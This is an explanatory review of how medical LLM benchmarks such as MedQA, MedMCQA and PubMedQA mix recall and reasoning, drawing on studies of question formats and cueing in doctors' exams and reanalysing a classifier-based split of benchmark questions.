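# Medical knowledge recall versus reasoning in LLM evaluation: how question formats change what is being tested

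## What do recall and reasoning mean in a medical test?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare them on medicine using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most medical benchmarks use questions from the exams doctors take. A high score usually counts as evidence that the model can both recall medical facts and reason from them to a conclusion about a patient.

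*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can look up a missing fact in a reference work but can't fix faulty inference that way. A developer who wants to improve a model, or a hospital that wants to use one, therefore needs to know whether a score reflects recall or reasoning.

### Two questions from real tests

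One item (a single test question with any answer options) reads "Meralgia paraesthetica is due to the involvement of", and its options are the femoral nerve, the sural nerve, the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh and the medial cutaneous nerve of the thigh. It comes from a collection of Indian entrance-examination questions that Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) published in *MedMCQA*. To answer it, a test-taker only has to remember that the condition involves the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh, and doesn't need to know that it causes numbness or burning of the outer thigh.

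The other item is a vignette, a short written description of a patient. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) took it from questions for the United States medical licensing examination in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* A 57-year-old man has had two months of weakness in his right arm and leg and keeps falling. Some of his relatives have had muscle or joint problems. His right forearm has wasted and the reflexes in that arm are weak, while his right leg is stiff and shows a Babinski sign (the big toe turns upward when the examiner strokes the sole). The test-taker must choose what is most likely associated with the cause of his condition. The options are two variants of immune-system genes (HLA-B8 and HLA-DR2), a viral infection, a mutation in the gene SMN1 and a mutation in the gene SOD1.

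Wasting and weak reflexes point to damage in the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Stiffness and a Babinski sign point to damage in the cells that run from the brain to the spinal cord. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) typically damages both. Neither the stem (the part of the item that poses the question) nor the options mention ALS, so the test-taker has to infer it from these signs. The family history suggests an inherited form, and SOD1 mutations cause some inherited ALS. The test-taker has to combine these facts to reach the answer, because no textbook links this man's case directly to SOD1.

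Recall means retrieving a medical fact that answers the question directly, as with the nerve of the thigh. Reasoning means combining facts with the details of a case to reach a conclusion that is not stored as a single fact. Memorisation means reproducing the answer to a particular test question seen in training. A model trained on a website containing the ALS item and its answer key could pick SOD1 without using the man's signs. Unlike a recalled fact, that memorised answer would not help with the next patient. The literature uses the term "memorisation" loosely. For example, *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that searches medical literature before it answers, uses "memorization of medical facts" to mean recall.

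### Why the two abilities mix

A neurologist who has seen a hundred people with ALS probably does not work through the vignette step by step. Psychologists who study doctors describe "illness scripts", which are stored knowledge of how a disease usually presents, and "dual-process" thinking, in which a fast, intuitive system handles familiar cases and a slow, analytical one takes over when a case does not fit. Thapa and colleagues review this work and note that in routine cases doctors can match symptoms to a disease by pattern recognition, without formally testing hypotheses. For the experienced neurologist, then, the ALS item is mostly recall. An LLM trained on thousands of textbook descriptions of ALS may also answer it mostly by recall.

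Reasoning can also answer a question meant to test recall. A student who has forgotten which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica, but remembers where it hurts and which nerve supplies that patch of skin, can work out the answer. Reasoning through the vignette also requires facts, since every step used one. A wrong answer gets the same mark whether it comes from a missing fact, a bad inference or a misread stem.

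Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tried to separate recall from reasoning by having a medical expert annotate 50 step-by-step answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Of the 34 answers that ended in the wrong choice, 22 contained correct recall of medical knowledge and 29 contained an incorrect reasoning step. Many answers showed both, so the expert could not attribute the failure to a single ability even within one short text. This difficulty is not unique to InstructGPT, which is now long out of date.

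"Recall" and "reasoning" therefore describe how a particular test-taker answers a question and only loosely describe the question itself, which is the main difficulty with every attempt to measure them separately.

### What an item asks, and how the answer is given

An item's content is what it asks for, such as a bare fact, a diagnosis or a reading of some data. Its format is how the test-taker gives the answer. A simple format doesn't imply simple content, though people who confuse the two often assume it does. *MedCite* (2025) sets side by side two yes/no items that have almost the same format but very different content. One asks whether medical hydrology is the same as spa, which is a question of vocabulary. The other asks whether anorectal endosonography (an ultrasound examination of the rectum) is valuable, which took a study to answer.

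Four formats recur in medical benchmarks. The ALS vignette can go into each of them, with the patient unchanged.

In the **yes/no** format, the question becomes "Is a mutation in SOD1 associated with the most likely cause of this man's symptoms?" The model only has to accept or reject a proposed answer, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The original format is **multiple-choice**. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, but the options also suggest possible diagnoses. Each is linked to a disease or a small group of diseases, such as SMN1 to spinal muscular atrophy and HLA-DR2 to multiple sclerosis. A test-taker can work back from the options to the diseases and ask which one fits the man, without having to think of ALS unprompted. Options can also contain a cue, which is any feature of the options or wording that points to the right answer without medical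 knowledge or reasoning. A wrong option, or distractor, is useful only if it tempts people who do not know the answer.

In the **free-text** format, the model sees no options and writes its own answer. *R2MED* (2025) includes instructions for converting an item to this format, which are to delete the options and then reword "Which of the following" as little as the grammar allows. The ALS item then becomes "What is most likely associated with the cause of this patient's symptoms?", which has dozens of fair answers. Asking for a gene helps, but not enough, because changes in a different gene, C9orf72, account for more inherited ALS than SOD1 does in people of European descent. The original options narrowed the question as well as helping the model answer it. Researchers also have to decide which written answers count as correct, and large studies often use a judge model for this, a language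 model that grades another model's answers.

An **explanation-graded** item requires the model to name the gene and explain why. The grader scores the explanation, either alone or together with the answer. The grader can give credit for linking the arm signs and the leg signs to two levels of damage, and can deny credit to a model that answered "SOD1" after diagnosing a stroke. Of the formats, this one gives the model the least help and takes the most work to grade.

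The nerve question still needs only one stored link in each of the same four formats. Changing the format affects how much help the model gets and can affect which of the two abilities it has to rely on, but it does not turn a recall item into a reasoning item.

### The five benchmarks

Most of the evidence on question format comes from five collections.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Size | Format | Typical content |
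|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing examinations and mock tests, with separate Chinese and Taiwanese sets | 12,723 English items, 1,273 of them for testing | Four options | Patient vignette, about 117 words |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance examinations and mock tests | 193,155 items | Four options | Short question in one of 21 subjects, about 13 words |
| PubMedQA | Titles and abstracts of research articles | 1,000 expert-labelled items, 500 of them for testing | Yes, no or maybe | Whether a study's results support a claim |
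| MedBullets | Board-preparation questions posted online in 2022 and 2023 | 308 items | Four or five options, with a written explanation | Patient vignette |
| MedXpertQA | US licensing and specialty examinations, textbooks and image collections | 4,460 items, 2,455 of them text only | Ten options (five for items with images) | Difficult specialist question, often a vignette |

MedQA is the benchmark cited in headlines. Jin, Pan and colleagues inspected 100 of its US items and found that 98 described a patient and two asked for a single piece of knowledge. In the set from mainland China, 75 of 100 items asked for a single fact, so MedQA contains two rather different tests. An item can also describe a patient and still test only recall. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, a doctor suspects rabies and has already taken scrapings from the patient's cornea, and the test-taker only has to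 name the test. Their automatic sorting classified only about a third of the items in eleven benchmarks as relying on reasoning.

People disagree about what **MedMCQA** tests. Pal and colleagues say that most of its questions are "non-factoid" and that the set calls on more than ten kinds of reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, describe the typical item as testing a single fact. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, lists fact retrieval alongside diagnosis, treatment and arithmetic. The sample items are similarly mixed. One asks which drug is a selective COX-2 inhibitor, and another asks what to give a child who has been convulsing for 50 minutes. But the questions average about 13 words, which leaves little room to describe a case, so "mostly recall" seems the safer description of the set as a whole.

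**PubMedQA** differs from the other tests in the group because it requires reasoning about a research paper rather than a patient's case. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) collected research articles whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and asked for an answer of yes, no or maybe based on the rest. One item asks whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others, and the answer is yes. In a sample of 200 items, 96.5% required reasoning about numbers. Some later studies, including *MedCite* and *SEMA-RAG*, remove the rest of the abstract too. The question and the three possible answers stay the same, but the model must then recall the finding or search for it.

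*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced **MedBullets**, a set of questions that imitate Steps 2 and 3 of the three-step US licensing examination. Those steps require applying knowledge to patients, whereas Step 1 relies more on textbook knowledge. Each question comes with an expert's explanation of why each option is right or wrong, which graders can compare with a model's explanation. The paper also split the MedQA test set by step. If Step 1 questions tested recall and the later ones tested reasoning, a model stronger in one ability should have scored differently on the two groups. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 77.8% on Step 1 questions and 79.6% on the rest. Either the model was about equally good at both, or the examiners' division does not correspond to a difference in what an LLM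 has to do.

*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is difficult by design. It started with 37,543 questions and cut them to 4,460, largely by discarding those that people or existing models found easy. Language models then reworded the questions and added distractors, partly to counter memorisation, and doctors checked the results. Low scores are to some extent built in, so they are weak evidence of how models would do on an ordinary examination. A language model also labelled each question "reasoning" or "understanding".

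### Construct validity, and why it matters now

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test in very small print measures eyesight as well as spelling. Even if its marks are accurate and the same pupils get the same marks every time, a teacher who treats them as a measure of spelling alone will draw the wrong conclusion about pupils with poor eyesight.

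Nananukul and Kejriwal name three ways a model could choose the correct answer to a medical question. It may reason through the case, recognise the answer among the options, or remember the question from training. All three earn the same mark, so a high score on a medical benchmark does not by itself show that a model can reason clinically, although it is usually read that way. Examiners can largely discount remembered questions with human candidates, since few people have read the question bank and nobody has read most of the public web, but an LLM may have read both.

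The question has become urgent because scores are now close to the maximum. In 2020, the best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the US MedQA items correctly. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2, up from 67.2% for its predecessor. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen current models from six providers, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place at 94.7%. Zuo and colleagues cite an even higher score, 96%, for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. The usual reference points are 60% for a pass and 87% for an expert.

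The expert figure, which comes from the comparison table of Liévin and colleagues, deserves some caution. Jin, Pan and colleagues had declined to give a human score for MedQA because the best students get nearly everything right and the weakest fail. Calling a model "above expert level" therefore compares it with one number for a group whose results vary widely.

It also holds on some benchmarks and not on others. The best 2026 score on PubMedQA, 81.6%, is a little above the 78% of a single human annotator. On MedMCQA, the set closest to pure recall, the best models surprisingly still trail, at 83.8% against an expert reference of 90%. That gap is weak evidence that models reason better than they remember, because all twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 48 of the 1,000 items, and typing errors in the options explain some of those failures.

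MedQA barely distinguishes the leading models now, and the top four scores are too close to separate statistically. Small models are catching up. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines and keep patient records on site, scored 91.9%, well above GPT-4's 86.1% in 2023. But the same model scored only 55.2% on the same questions without the answer options, so the higher score alone is not sufficient evidence of clinical ability.

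## What did exams for doctors show about question format?

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps run the US licensing examination, introduced multiple-choice questions in the 1950s. Some state medical boards objected so strongly that they stopped recognising its examinations, according to *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023). The usual objection is that doctors have to think of a diagnosis themselves, and a candidate who can pick it from a list may not be able to do that.

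### The cueing effect

Educators call this the cueing effect. In positive cueing, the options lead a candidate to a right answer they could not have produced alone. In negative cueing, a wrong option draws away a candidate who would otherwise have written the right answer. Cueing includes recognising a half-forgotten diagnostic test in a list, which may take some medical knowledge, as well as spotting giveaways in the wording.

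Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, gave 266 students at Imperial College London the same 15 vignettes twice. The students first typed an answer of about one to three words, then chose from a list, and could not go back. One vignette described a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Only 42 students thought of testing for ketones, and another 165 chose that test once they saw it in the list. Scores were higher on all 15 questions when students chose from a list.

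The same group then ran a much larger study, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (Sam, Westacott and colleagues, 2019), in which 1,417 students from 20 UK medical schools answered 50 questions in both formats. Students scored 21 percentage points higher when they were given options. On the average question, 42.7% of those who hadn't written the right answer later picked it from the options, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing among five.

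The 42.7% mixes partial knowledge, recognition and luck, so it doesn't show that the options gave the answer away. A student who can rule out three of the five options for sound medical reasons has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. The students had also read every question before. Sam, Field and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Very-short-answer questions* that order matters. They randomly assigned 299 students to take one format or the other first, and the gap between formats shrank when the options came first, presumably because some students remembered them when they had to write their answers.

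Mee and colleagues avoided this problem by never showing a candidate the same item twice. They took items from the US licensing examination, wrote a written-answer version of each, and placed both versions at random in an internal medicine exam that typically counted towards students' grades. Across 71 items, candidates got 80% right with answer options and 65% without them. This 15-point gap is the best estimate of how much removing the options lowers people's scores.

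Guessing explains little of it, because candidates who guess blindly should choose each option about equally often, but the least popular wrong option attracted only 1% of candidates on average.

Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled results from six groups of students and found no significant difference between the two formats. After they dropped one group that had done better on the written questions, the rest scored 0.86 standard deviations lower on written questions than on multiple choice. The pooled figure adds little to the NBME experiment because it comes from only three studies and depends on that exclusion.

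Negative cueing is less common. Thirteen of the 71 NBME items were at least slightly easier without options. In a small study, *Thinking differently* (Sam, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), one question was about the first drug to give in mild to moderate ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Four of eight students wrote the right drug, while none of the 13 who saw the options chose it. The cause of such results is still unclear. Researchers had long blamed a single very tempting distractor, but Mee and colleagues found that distractors were not significantly more popular in the items that were harder with options.

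### Do the formats rank candidates differently?

A lower score without answer options could mean that the written test measures a different ability, or that it measures the same ability with harder questions. If the abilities differ, some candidates should do well in one format and badly in the other.

In exams for doctors, the choice between written answers and multiple choice mostly didn't change what was tested. *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning task?* (Schauber, Hautz and colleagues, 2021) cites a correlation of 0.83 between scores in the two formats on identical cases. Schuwirth, van der Vleuten and colleagues found modest but stable differences in difficulty and almost equal reliability (0.88 for written answers, 0.87 for multiple choice). Schuwirth and van der Vleuten concluded that response format has less influence on what a test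 measures than people tend to think. Outside medicine, *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (2022) reports the same pattern for general knowledge, where the format changed how hard the questions were but not how people ranked.

Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, suggests phasing out open-ended questions in final examinations. They cost more to mark and are less reliable, and Hift finds no good evidence that they test higher-order thinking better.

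The correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion because, as Schauber and colleagues point out, very different mental processes can lead to the same score. In their experiment, 54 students in Berlin examined simulated patients with breathlessness, then either typed a diagnosis or chose from a list of 20. For pneumonia, 93% were right with the list and 92% without it. For a dangerous fast heart rhythm, the figures were 44% and 23%. With 27 students in each group, the figures for a single case are rough, but they suggest that a list helps most with diagnoses that students don't readily think of.

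### What candidates say they are doing

Think-aloud studies ask candidates to describe their thoughts as they answer, or just afterwards. Surry, Torre and Durning (2017), in *Exploring examinee behaviours as validity evidence for multiple-choice question examinations*, interviewed three students, five doctors in training and six senior physicians about 15 multiple-choice vignettes. The participants described the mixture of analysis and quick pattern recognition that psychologists expect of doctors at work. They also described test-taking behaviour that seemed "inauthentic" to the researchers. So multiple-choice vignettes can prompt both real clinical reasoning and exam technique.

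*Thinking differently* compared the formats directly. Twenty-one final-year students answered eight questions in writing and eight by choosing from options, then explained how they had reached each answer. The researchers calculated how often students used each method as a share of the times they could have used it.

| What students did | Written answer | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical reasoning, all methods | 41% | 35% |
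| Picked out the key features of the case | 38% | 23% |
| Test-taking behaviour, all methods | 16% | 27% |
| Relied on buzzwords | 17% | 33% |
| Said they were unsure of the answer | 25% | 7% |

Students used the answer options 77% of the time, which accounts for most of the rise in test-taking behaviour. Excluding use of the options lowers the 27% to about 20%, by a rough recalculation. The difference in analytical reasoning is also small, and it relies on volunteers' memories of what they were thinking.

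The interviews are more informative than the percentages. One student was unsure of the diagnosis until serum electrophoresis, a blood test for multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer), appeared among the options. The student said that seeing it "swung me definitely more towards multiple myeloma", so the list had supplied the disease as well as the test. Another student, who had to write an answer, attributed the high calcium and low haemoglobin to prostate cancer that had spread and asked for the wrong test.

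*Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data* (2022), an NBME study that tracked candidates' eye movements, found that candidates who looked at the options before the patient's details generally had poorer results. This may be because those who lack the knowledge turn to the options first.

### Does the stem matter more than the format?

Medical educators often claim that the thinking a question provokes depends more on what the stem contains than on how the candidate responds. The best direct evidence comes from *Do short cases elicit different thinking processes than factual knowledge questions do?* (Schuwirth et al., 2001), in which 20 general practitioners and 20 students thought aloud while answering short cases and factual questions matched to them.

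The factual questions mostly led to "true-false" considerations, where a statement is either right or wrong. The cases led to "vector" considerations, which have a direction and a size. In the ALS vignette, for example, the Babinski sign is strong evidence of damage to the nerve cells that run down from the brain, while the relatives' muscle problems are weak evidence of an inherited disease. The general practitioners also rearranged the details of a case as they thought, whereas students reread them in the order given. The two groups did not differ in this way on the factual questions.

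*Comparison of the level of cognitive processing* supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. It rates 98.1% of case-based questions as requiring higher-order thinking, compared with 33.7% of the others. However, it rates the questions without observing anyone answering them, and 98.1% seems too high because a vignette can end by asking for a simple fact, as the rabies item did.

Response format also changes how candidates think. *Thinking differently* describes an earlier experiment in which doctors in training who had to write a short answer reasoned more from the data towards a diagnosis. When given a long list of options, they more often started from a possible diagnosis and tested it against the case. Schuwirth and colleagues compared kinds of stem, and the later studies compared response formats. None of these studies compared both at once on the same measure, so the claim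 that the stem matters more than the format goes beyond the evidence. A safer reading is that the stem determines whether candidates have anything to reason about, and the format determines how much of the reasoning they must do unaided.

### Covering the options

Examiners turned these lessons into advice for question writers. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) says questions should test the application of knowledge rather than the recall of an isolated fact. Under its "cover-the-options" rule, a candidate should usually be able to answer after reading only the stem.

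The guide illustrates the rule with two items on pseudogout, a painful joint disease caused by crystals. The flawed item is "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?", followed by unrelated statements about heredity, pain, sex and treatment. Nobody could answer it with the options covered. The good item describes a man with a swollen knee, gives the crystal and X-ray findings, and asks for the most appropriate drug treatment. A candidate can work out the disease and think of an anti-inflammatory drug before seeing ibuprofen in the list. But a doctor might reasonably answer colchicine, which is not among the options.

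Mee and colleagues tested the rule, although that was not their aim. They took 100 items that had passed the licensing examination's checks, removed the options and adjusted the wording of the questions. Three physicians then read a sample of the answers and judged 29 of the items too ambiguous to mark fairly. "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" is clear above a list of five laboratory tests, but without the list it has many defensible answers. One of the remaining items had the answer "No further testing is indicated", which few people would think to write when asked for a next step.

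The 15-point gap therefore comes from questions that physicians had already screened for ambiguity. A researcher who deletes the options from a medical benchmark without that screening will mark some good answers wrong, and the lower score will make the model look less capable than it is.

### What changes when the candidate is a language model

All of this evidence comes from people, and some of it depends on how people learn and forget. The NBME keeps its questions secure, so candidates should be seeing them for the first time. Familiarity quickly spoils the comparison, even in humans. *Thinking differently* had to discard students' accounts of four multiple-choice questions because the students remembered the written versions from earlier in the session. A student who revises from old exam papers tends to forget the wording and remember some of the medicine, but a model may retain both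 because its memory for text is far larger and less selective.

The argument for vignettes also assumes that the case is unfamiliar to the candidate. In Schuwirth and colleagues' experiment, general practitioners gave an immediate answer twice as often as students did, which is consistent with their recognising more of the cases. Nearly every standard vignette could be similarly familiar to a model, so a question that requires reasoning from a student might test only recall in a model.

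Students and models may also guess differently. *The Role of the Availability Heuristic in Multiple-Choice Answering Behaviour* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) examines how people choose the option that comes to mind most easily, which researchers usually measure by how often a person has encountered it. Students encounter diseases in lectures and on wards, while models are trained on text, where diseases appear in proportion to how often people write about them. A model could therefore choose an option because it is common in text, which may have little to do with the patient.

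Examiners also treat a test as a sample. The NBME guide recommends spreading 100 or more questions across a subject, so that the score also indicates how well a student knows the material that wasn't tested. This inference works for students partly because they have followed a syllabus that covers that material, but even then it needs care. *How to write short cases for assessing problem solving skills* explains that examiners gave up long patient simulations after finding that skill on one case did not carry over to others as they had assumed. A model's training text may cover popular exam topics heavily and other topics thinly, and a hundred exam questions would not reveal the thinly covered ones.

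The correlations between formats are perhaps the riskiest findings to apply to models. Students who recognise more answers also tend to produce more of them, probably because both abilities grow over the same years of study. Models don't develop the two abilities through that shared process. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B lost about 37 points on MedQA without the options, more than twice the loss in the NBME experiment, though ambiguity in the questions may explain some of the drop. If models lose very different amounts, the model that scores highest with options may not do so without them, despite the correlation of 0.83 among medical students.

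## Can questions be sorted into recall and reasoning by content?

If the stem determines whether a candidate has anything to reason about, researchers could keep a benchmark's format, sort its questions by content, and score models separately on questions that require recalling a fact and questions that require inference. Thapa and colleagues did this for eleven benchmarks in a 2025 preprint, and the published version, *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds further checks. They call the groups "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" because they wanted a practical division and didn't expect a perfect one.

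### Training a program to sort questions

The eleven benchmarks hold 12,609 questions, too many for a few doctors to label, so Thapa and colleagues trained PubMedBERT to do it. PubMedBERT is a small language model built from medical research abstracts. The text-only part of MedXpertQA has 1,861 questions labeled "reasoning" and 589 labeled "understanding", and they used most of these for training. PubMedBERT then estimated the probability that each question in the eleven benchmarks was reasoning-heavy. The 4,138 questions (32.8%) with a probability above 0.75 counted as reasoning-heavy.

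That figure depends on the original MedXpertQA labels, which GPT-4o assigned, although Thapa and colleagues describe them as expert annotations. Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and an expert's explanation, and asked whether the question mainly tested knowledge or reasoning. Human experts then reviewed 490 of the labels for text-only questions and found 28 wrong. That error rate, just under 6%, may understate the problem, because a reviewer who sees a label already in place may be inclined to accept it. When two medically trained members of Thapa's team labelled 100 questions themselves, they agreed with the MedXpertQA labels only 79% of the time and with each other 82% of the time.

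The same 100 questions, half from each group, served as the test for PubMedBERT and several alternatives.

| Who or what sorted the questions | Agreement with the MedXpertQA labels |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| A formula that only counts words | 72% |
| Medically trained annotators | 79% |
| PubMedBERT | 81% |

PubMedBERT did about as well as a person. GPT-4o could reproduce only 62% of the labels, which is odd because it had produced them itself. Zuo and colleagues had shown it the expert's explanation when it labeled the questions, and Thapa and colleagues presumably did not. If so, the label depends partly on how an expert happened to explain the answer, and a reader can't always recover it from the question.

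### How many questions call for reasoning?

A classifier that is wrong a fifth of the time can badly distort a count. Suppose that PubMedBERT's errors split evenly, so that it recognises 81% of the true reasoning questions and mistakes 19% of the recall questions for reasoning. If the true share of reasoning questions is *p*, then

0.81*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*) = 0.328

and so *p* = (0.328 + 0.81 − 1) / 0.62, or about 22%. Recall questions are the larger group, so the mistakes made on them inflate the reasoning pile by more than the missed reasoning questions shrink it.

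A second check leads to a different answer. Thapa and colleagues took 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 that PubMedBERT had called reasoning-heavy and 50 that it had called knowledge-heavy, and medical experts labelled them without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 85%. This sample shows how often each of PubMedBERT's verdicts is right. If the errors again split evenly, 85% of the reasoning pile belongs there and 15% of the knowledge pile should join it:

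0.85 × 0.328 + 0.15 × 0.672 ≈ 0.38

The 22% and 38% estimates both assume an even split of errors. The 22% estimate also assumes that PubMedBERT makes mistakes at the same rate on other benchmarks as on MedXpertQA, and that its 81% was measured with the same 0.75 cut-off used for the sorting.

The errors in the first check were not evenly split. PubMedBERT mislabeled 6 of the 50 reasoning questions as recall and 13 of the 50 recall questions as reasoning. (The published chart seems to have its axes swapped, since only this reading gives 50 questions of each kind.) With those error rates, the estimated share of reasoning questions falls to about 11%. The 38% estimate deserves more weight because it comes from the benchmarks PubMedBERT was sorting, but 100 questions are too few to narrow the range beyond roughly 10% to 40%.

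Even if every label were correct, the 32.8% figure would describe only this collection of questions. A third of them come from MedMCQA, which is mostly recall, and the 308 MedBullets questions appear twice, once with four options and once with five. If each benchmark counted equally, the reasoning share would be about 41%. The paper's conclusion that current evaluations "largely measure factual recall" is fair for MedMCQA but wrong for MedBullets, where PubMedBERT classed 98% of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

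Other researchers also draw the line elsewhere. *Medmarks* classes only about 2% of the US questions in MedQA as single-fact recall, because it treats nearly every patient case as clinical reasoning. PubMedBERT classes 35% as recall. It also classed 96% of PubMedQA's questions as knowledge-heavy, while the benchmark's creators judged that almost all of a sample required reasoning about numbers. PubMedBERT had learned from exam questions, where reasoning usually involves a patient, so it had little chance to learn to recognize reasoning about a study.

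### Do models reason worse than they recall?

Thapa and colleagues found that models scored lower on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small open model trained for medical reasoning, got 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions right and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, got 77.0% and 68.9%. Taken at face value, these gaps mean the models can recall more medical knowledge than they can apply.

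The results for single benchmarks point the other way. Here are HuatuoGPT-o1's scores on five of them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy | Score on knowledge-heavy | Score on reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% | 58.2% | 63.6% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% | 79.9% | 90.5% |
| MedBullets (four options) | 308 | 97.7% | 42.9% | 53.8% |
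| MedXpertQA (text only) | 2,450 | 68.3% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| All eleven benchmarks | 12,609 | 32.8% | 56.9% | 44.8% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 did at least as well on the reasoning-heavy questions as on the knowledge-heavy ones in all five of these benchmarks, and in eight of the eleven overall. Some of the groups are tiny, though, and MedBullets has only seven knowledge-heavy questions. When all the questions are combined, the model's average is lower on the reasoning-heavy ones because MedXpertQA supplies 40% of them but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. MedXpertQA is difficult by design, so every model scores badly on both kinds, which pulls down the reasoning average far more than the knowledge average.

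When the scores are recalculated without MedXpertQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 gets about 61% on knowledge-heavy questions and 64% on reasoning-heavy ones, while o4-mini gets roughly 81% and 86%. The reported gap therefore comes mostly from mixing an unusually hard benchmark with easier ones, and it shouldn't be cited as evidence that models reason worse than they recall.

A smaller gap may still exist within some question sets. In MedQA, where every question has the same format, the study's five general-purpose models scored 3 to 7 points lower on reasoning-heavy questions. But on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same models scored 6 to 10 points higher on the reasoning-heavy ones.

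A reasoning question can also be hard for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Zuo and colleagues report that people preparing for their licensing exams correctly answered 45.4% of the "understanding" questions in text-only MedXpertQA and 41.7% of the "reasoning" ones. The same gap in a model's scores would reflect the difficulty people also have with these questions, not a special weakness in inference.

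A real exam allows a cleaner comparison because nobody filtered its questions to defeat language models. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 176 questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. The researchers classed 105 as clinical cases and 71 as theoretical.

| | Clinical cases | Theoretical questions |
|---|---|---|
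| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% |
| OpenAI o1 | 94% | 92% |
| Panel of exam instructors | 94% | 94% |
| Average candidate | 59% | 54% |

The models and the candidates did slightly better on cases, though none of the differences was statistically significant. How hard candidates found a question mattered much more. GPT-4o correctly answered all 32 of the questions that candidates found easiest, but only 8 of the 13 they found hardest. A comparison of recall with reasoning therefore needs questions of equal difficulty, and neither Thapa's groups nor the Spanish ones were matched for difficulty.

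Some newer benchmarks change the format along with the content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests knowledge of guidelines with multiple-choice questions and the interpretation of clinical data with open-ended ones. If a model does worse on the open-ended questions, the cause could be the reasoning they require or the lack of answer options.

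### Long questions and short cuts

In MedXpertQA, reasoning questions average 115 words and the others 64. Some of this difference is natural, because describing a case takes words. But Zuo and colleagues also told GPT-4o to consider the amount of information in a question when labelling it, so the labels that PubMedBERT learned from partly reflect length.

Two of PubMedBERT's mistakes suggest that it picked this up. One question describes a 47-year-old woman with thirst, frequent urination, high blood pressure and a full set of blood results, then asks for the best screening test for kidney disease. PubMedBERT classed it as reasoning-heavy, but the medical expert classed it as knowledge-heavy, since anyone who remembers that the test is a urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio can ignore most of the case details. The other question describes, in three short sentences, a boy with bleeding gums,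 bleeding into his joints and uncles with the same problem, then asks which clotting factor he lacks. PubMedBERT classed it as knowledge-heavy, but the expert thought it required reasoning, presumably because the candidate has to work out that the boy has haemophilia.

A more accurate classifier would fix these errors, but its labels would still describe how the question writer expected a question to be solved, which may not be how a model solves it. One of Thapa's examples of a reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who becomes breathless while repairing a tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are small. The test-taker is meant to infer that he has absorbed an insecticide that overstimulates the nerves, and then choose its antidotes, atropine and pralidoxime. But farm machinery, small pupils and wheezing often appear together in exam books, so a model could recall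 "atropine" directly and still get credit for reasoning.

### Planting a wrong answer

Thapa and colleagues tried to test how a model reaches its answer by interfering with the process. They wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option and a remark that it should think again, and had the model continue from there. Doctors also start from first impressions that turn out to be wrong, so recovering from one is a useful part of clinical reasoning.

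Small medical models did badly. MedReason, a version of Meta's Llama model that Thapa and colleagues had trained on a public set of step-by-step medical explanations, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, and it repeated the planted answer in 86% of its errors. HuatuoGPT-o1 fell from 52.9% to 45.2%. Stronger general models mostly recovered. DeepSeek-R1 lost under 4 points and o4-mini went from 74.4% to 74.3%, so by 2025 this was already a problem of weaker models.

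The test adds information that a plain score leaves out. MedReason and HuatuoGPT-o1 seem about equally good on ordinary questions, but MedReason is far more easily swayed. That difference matters to anyone planning to let doctors suggest diagnoses to a model.

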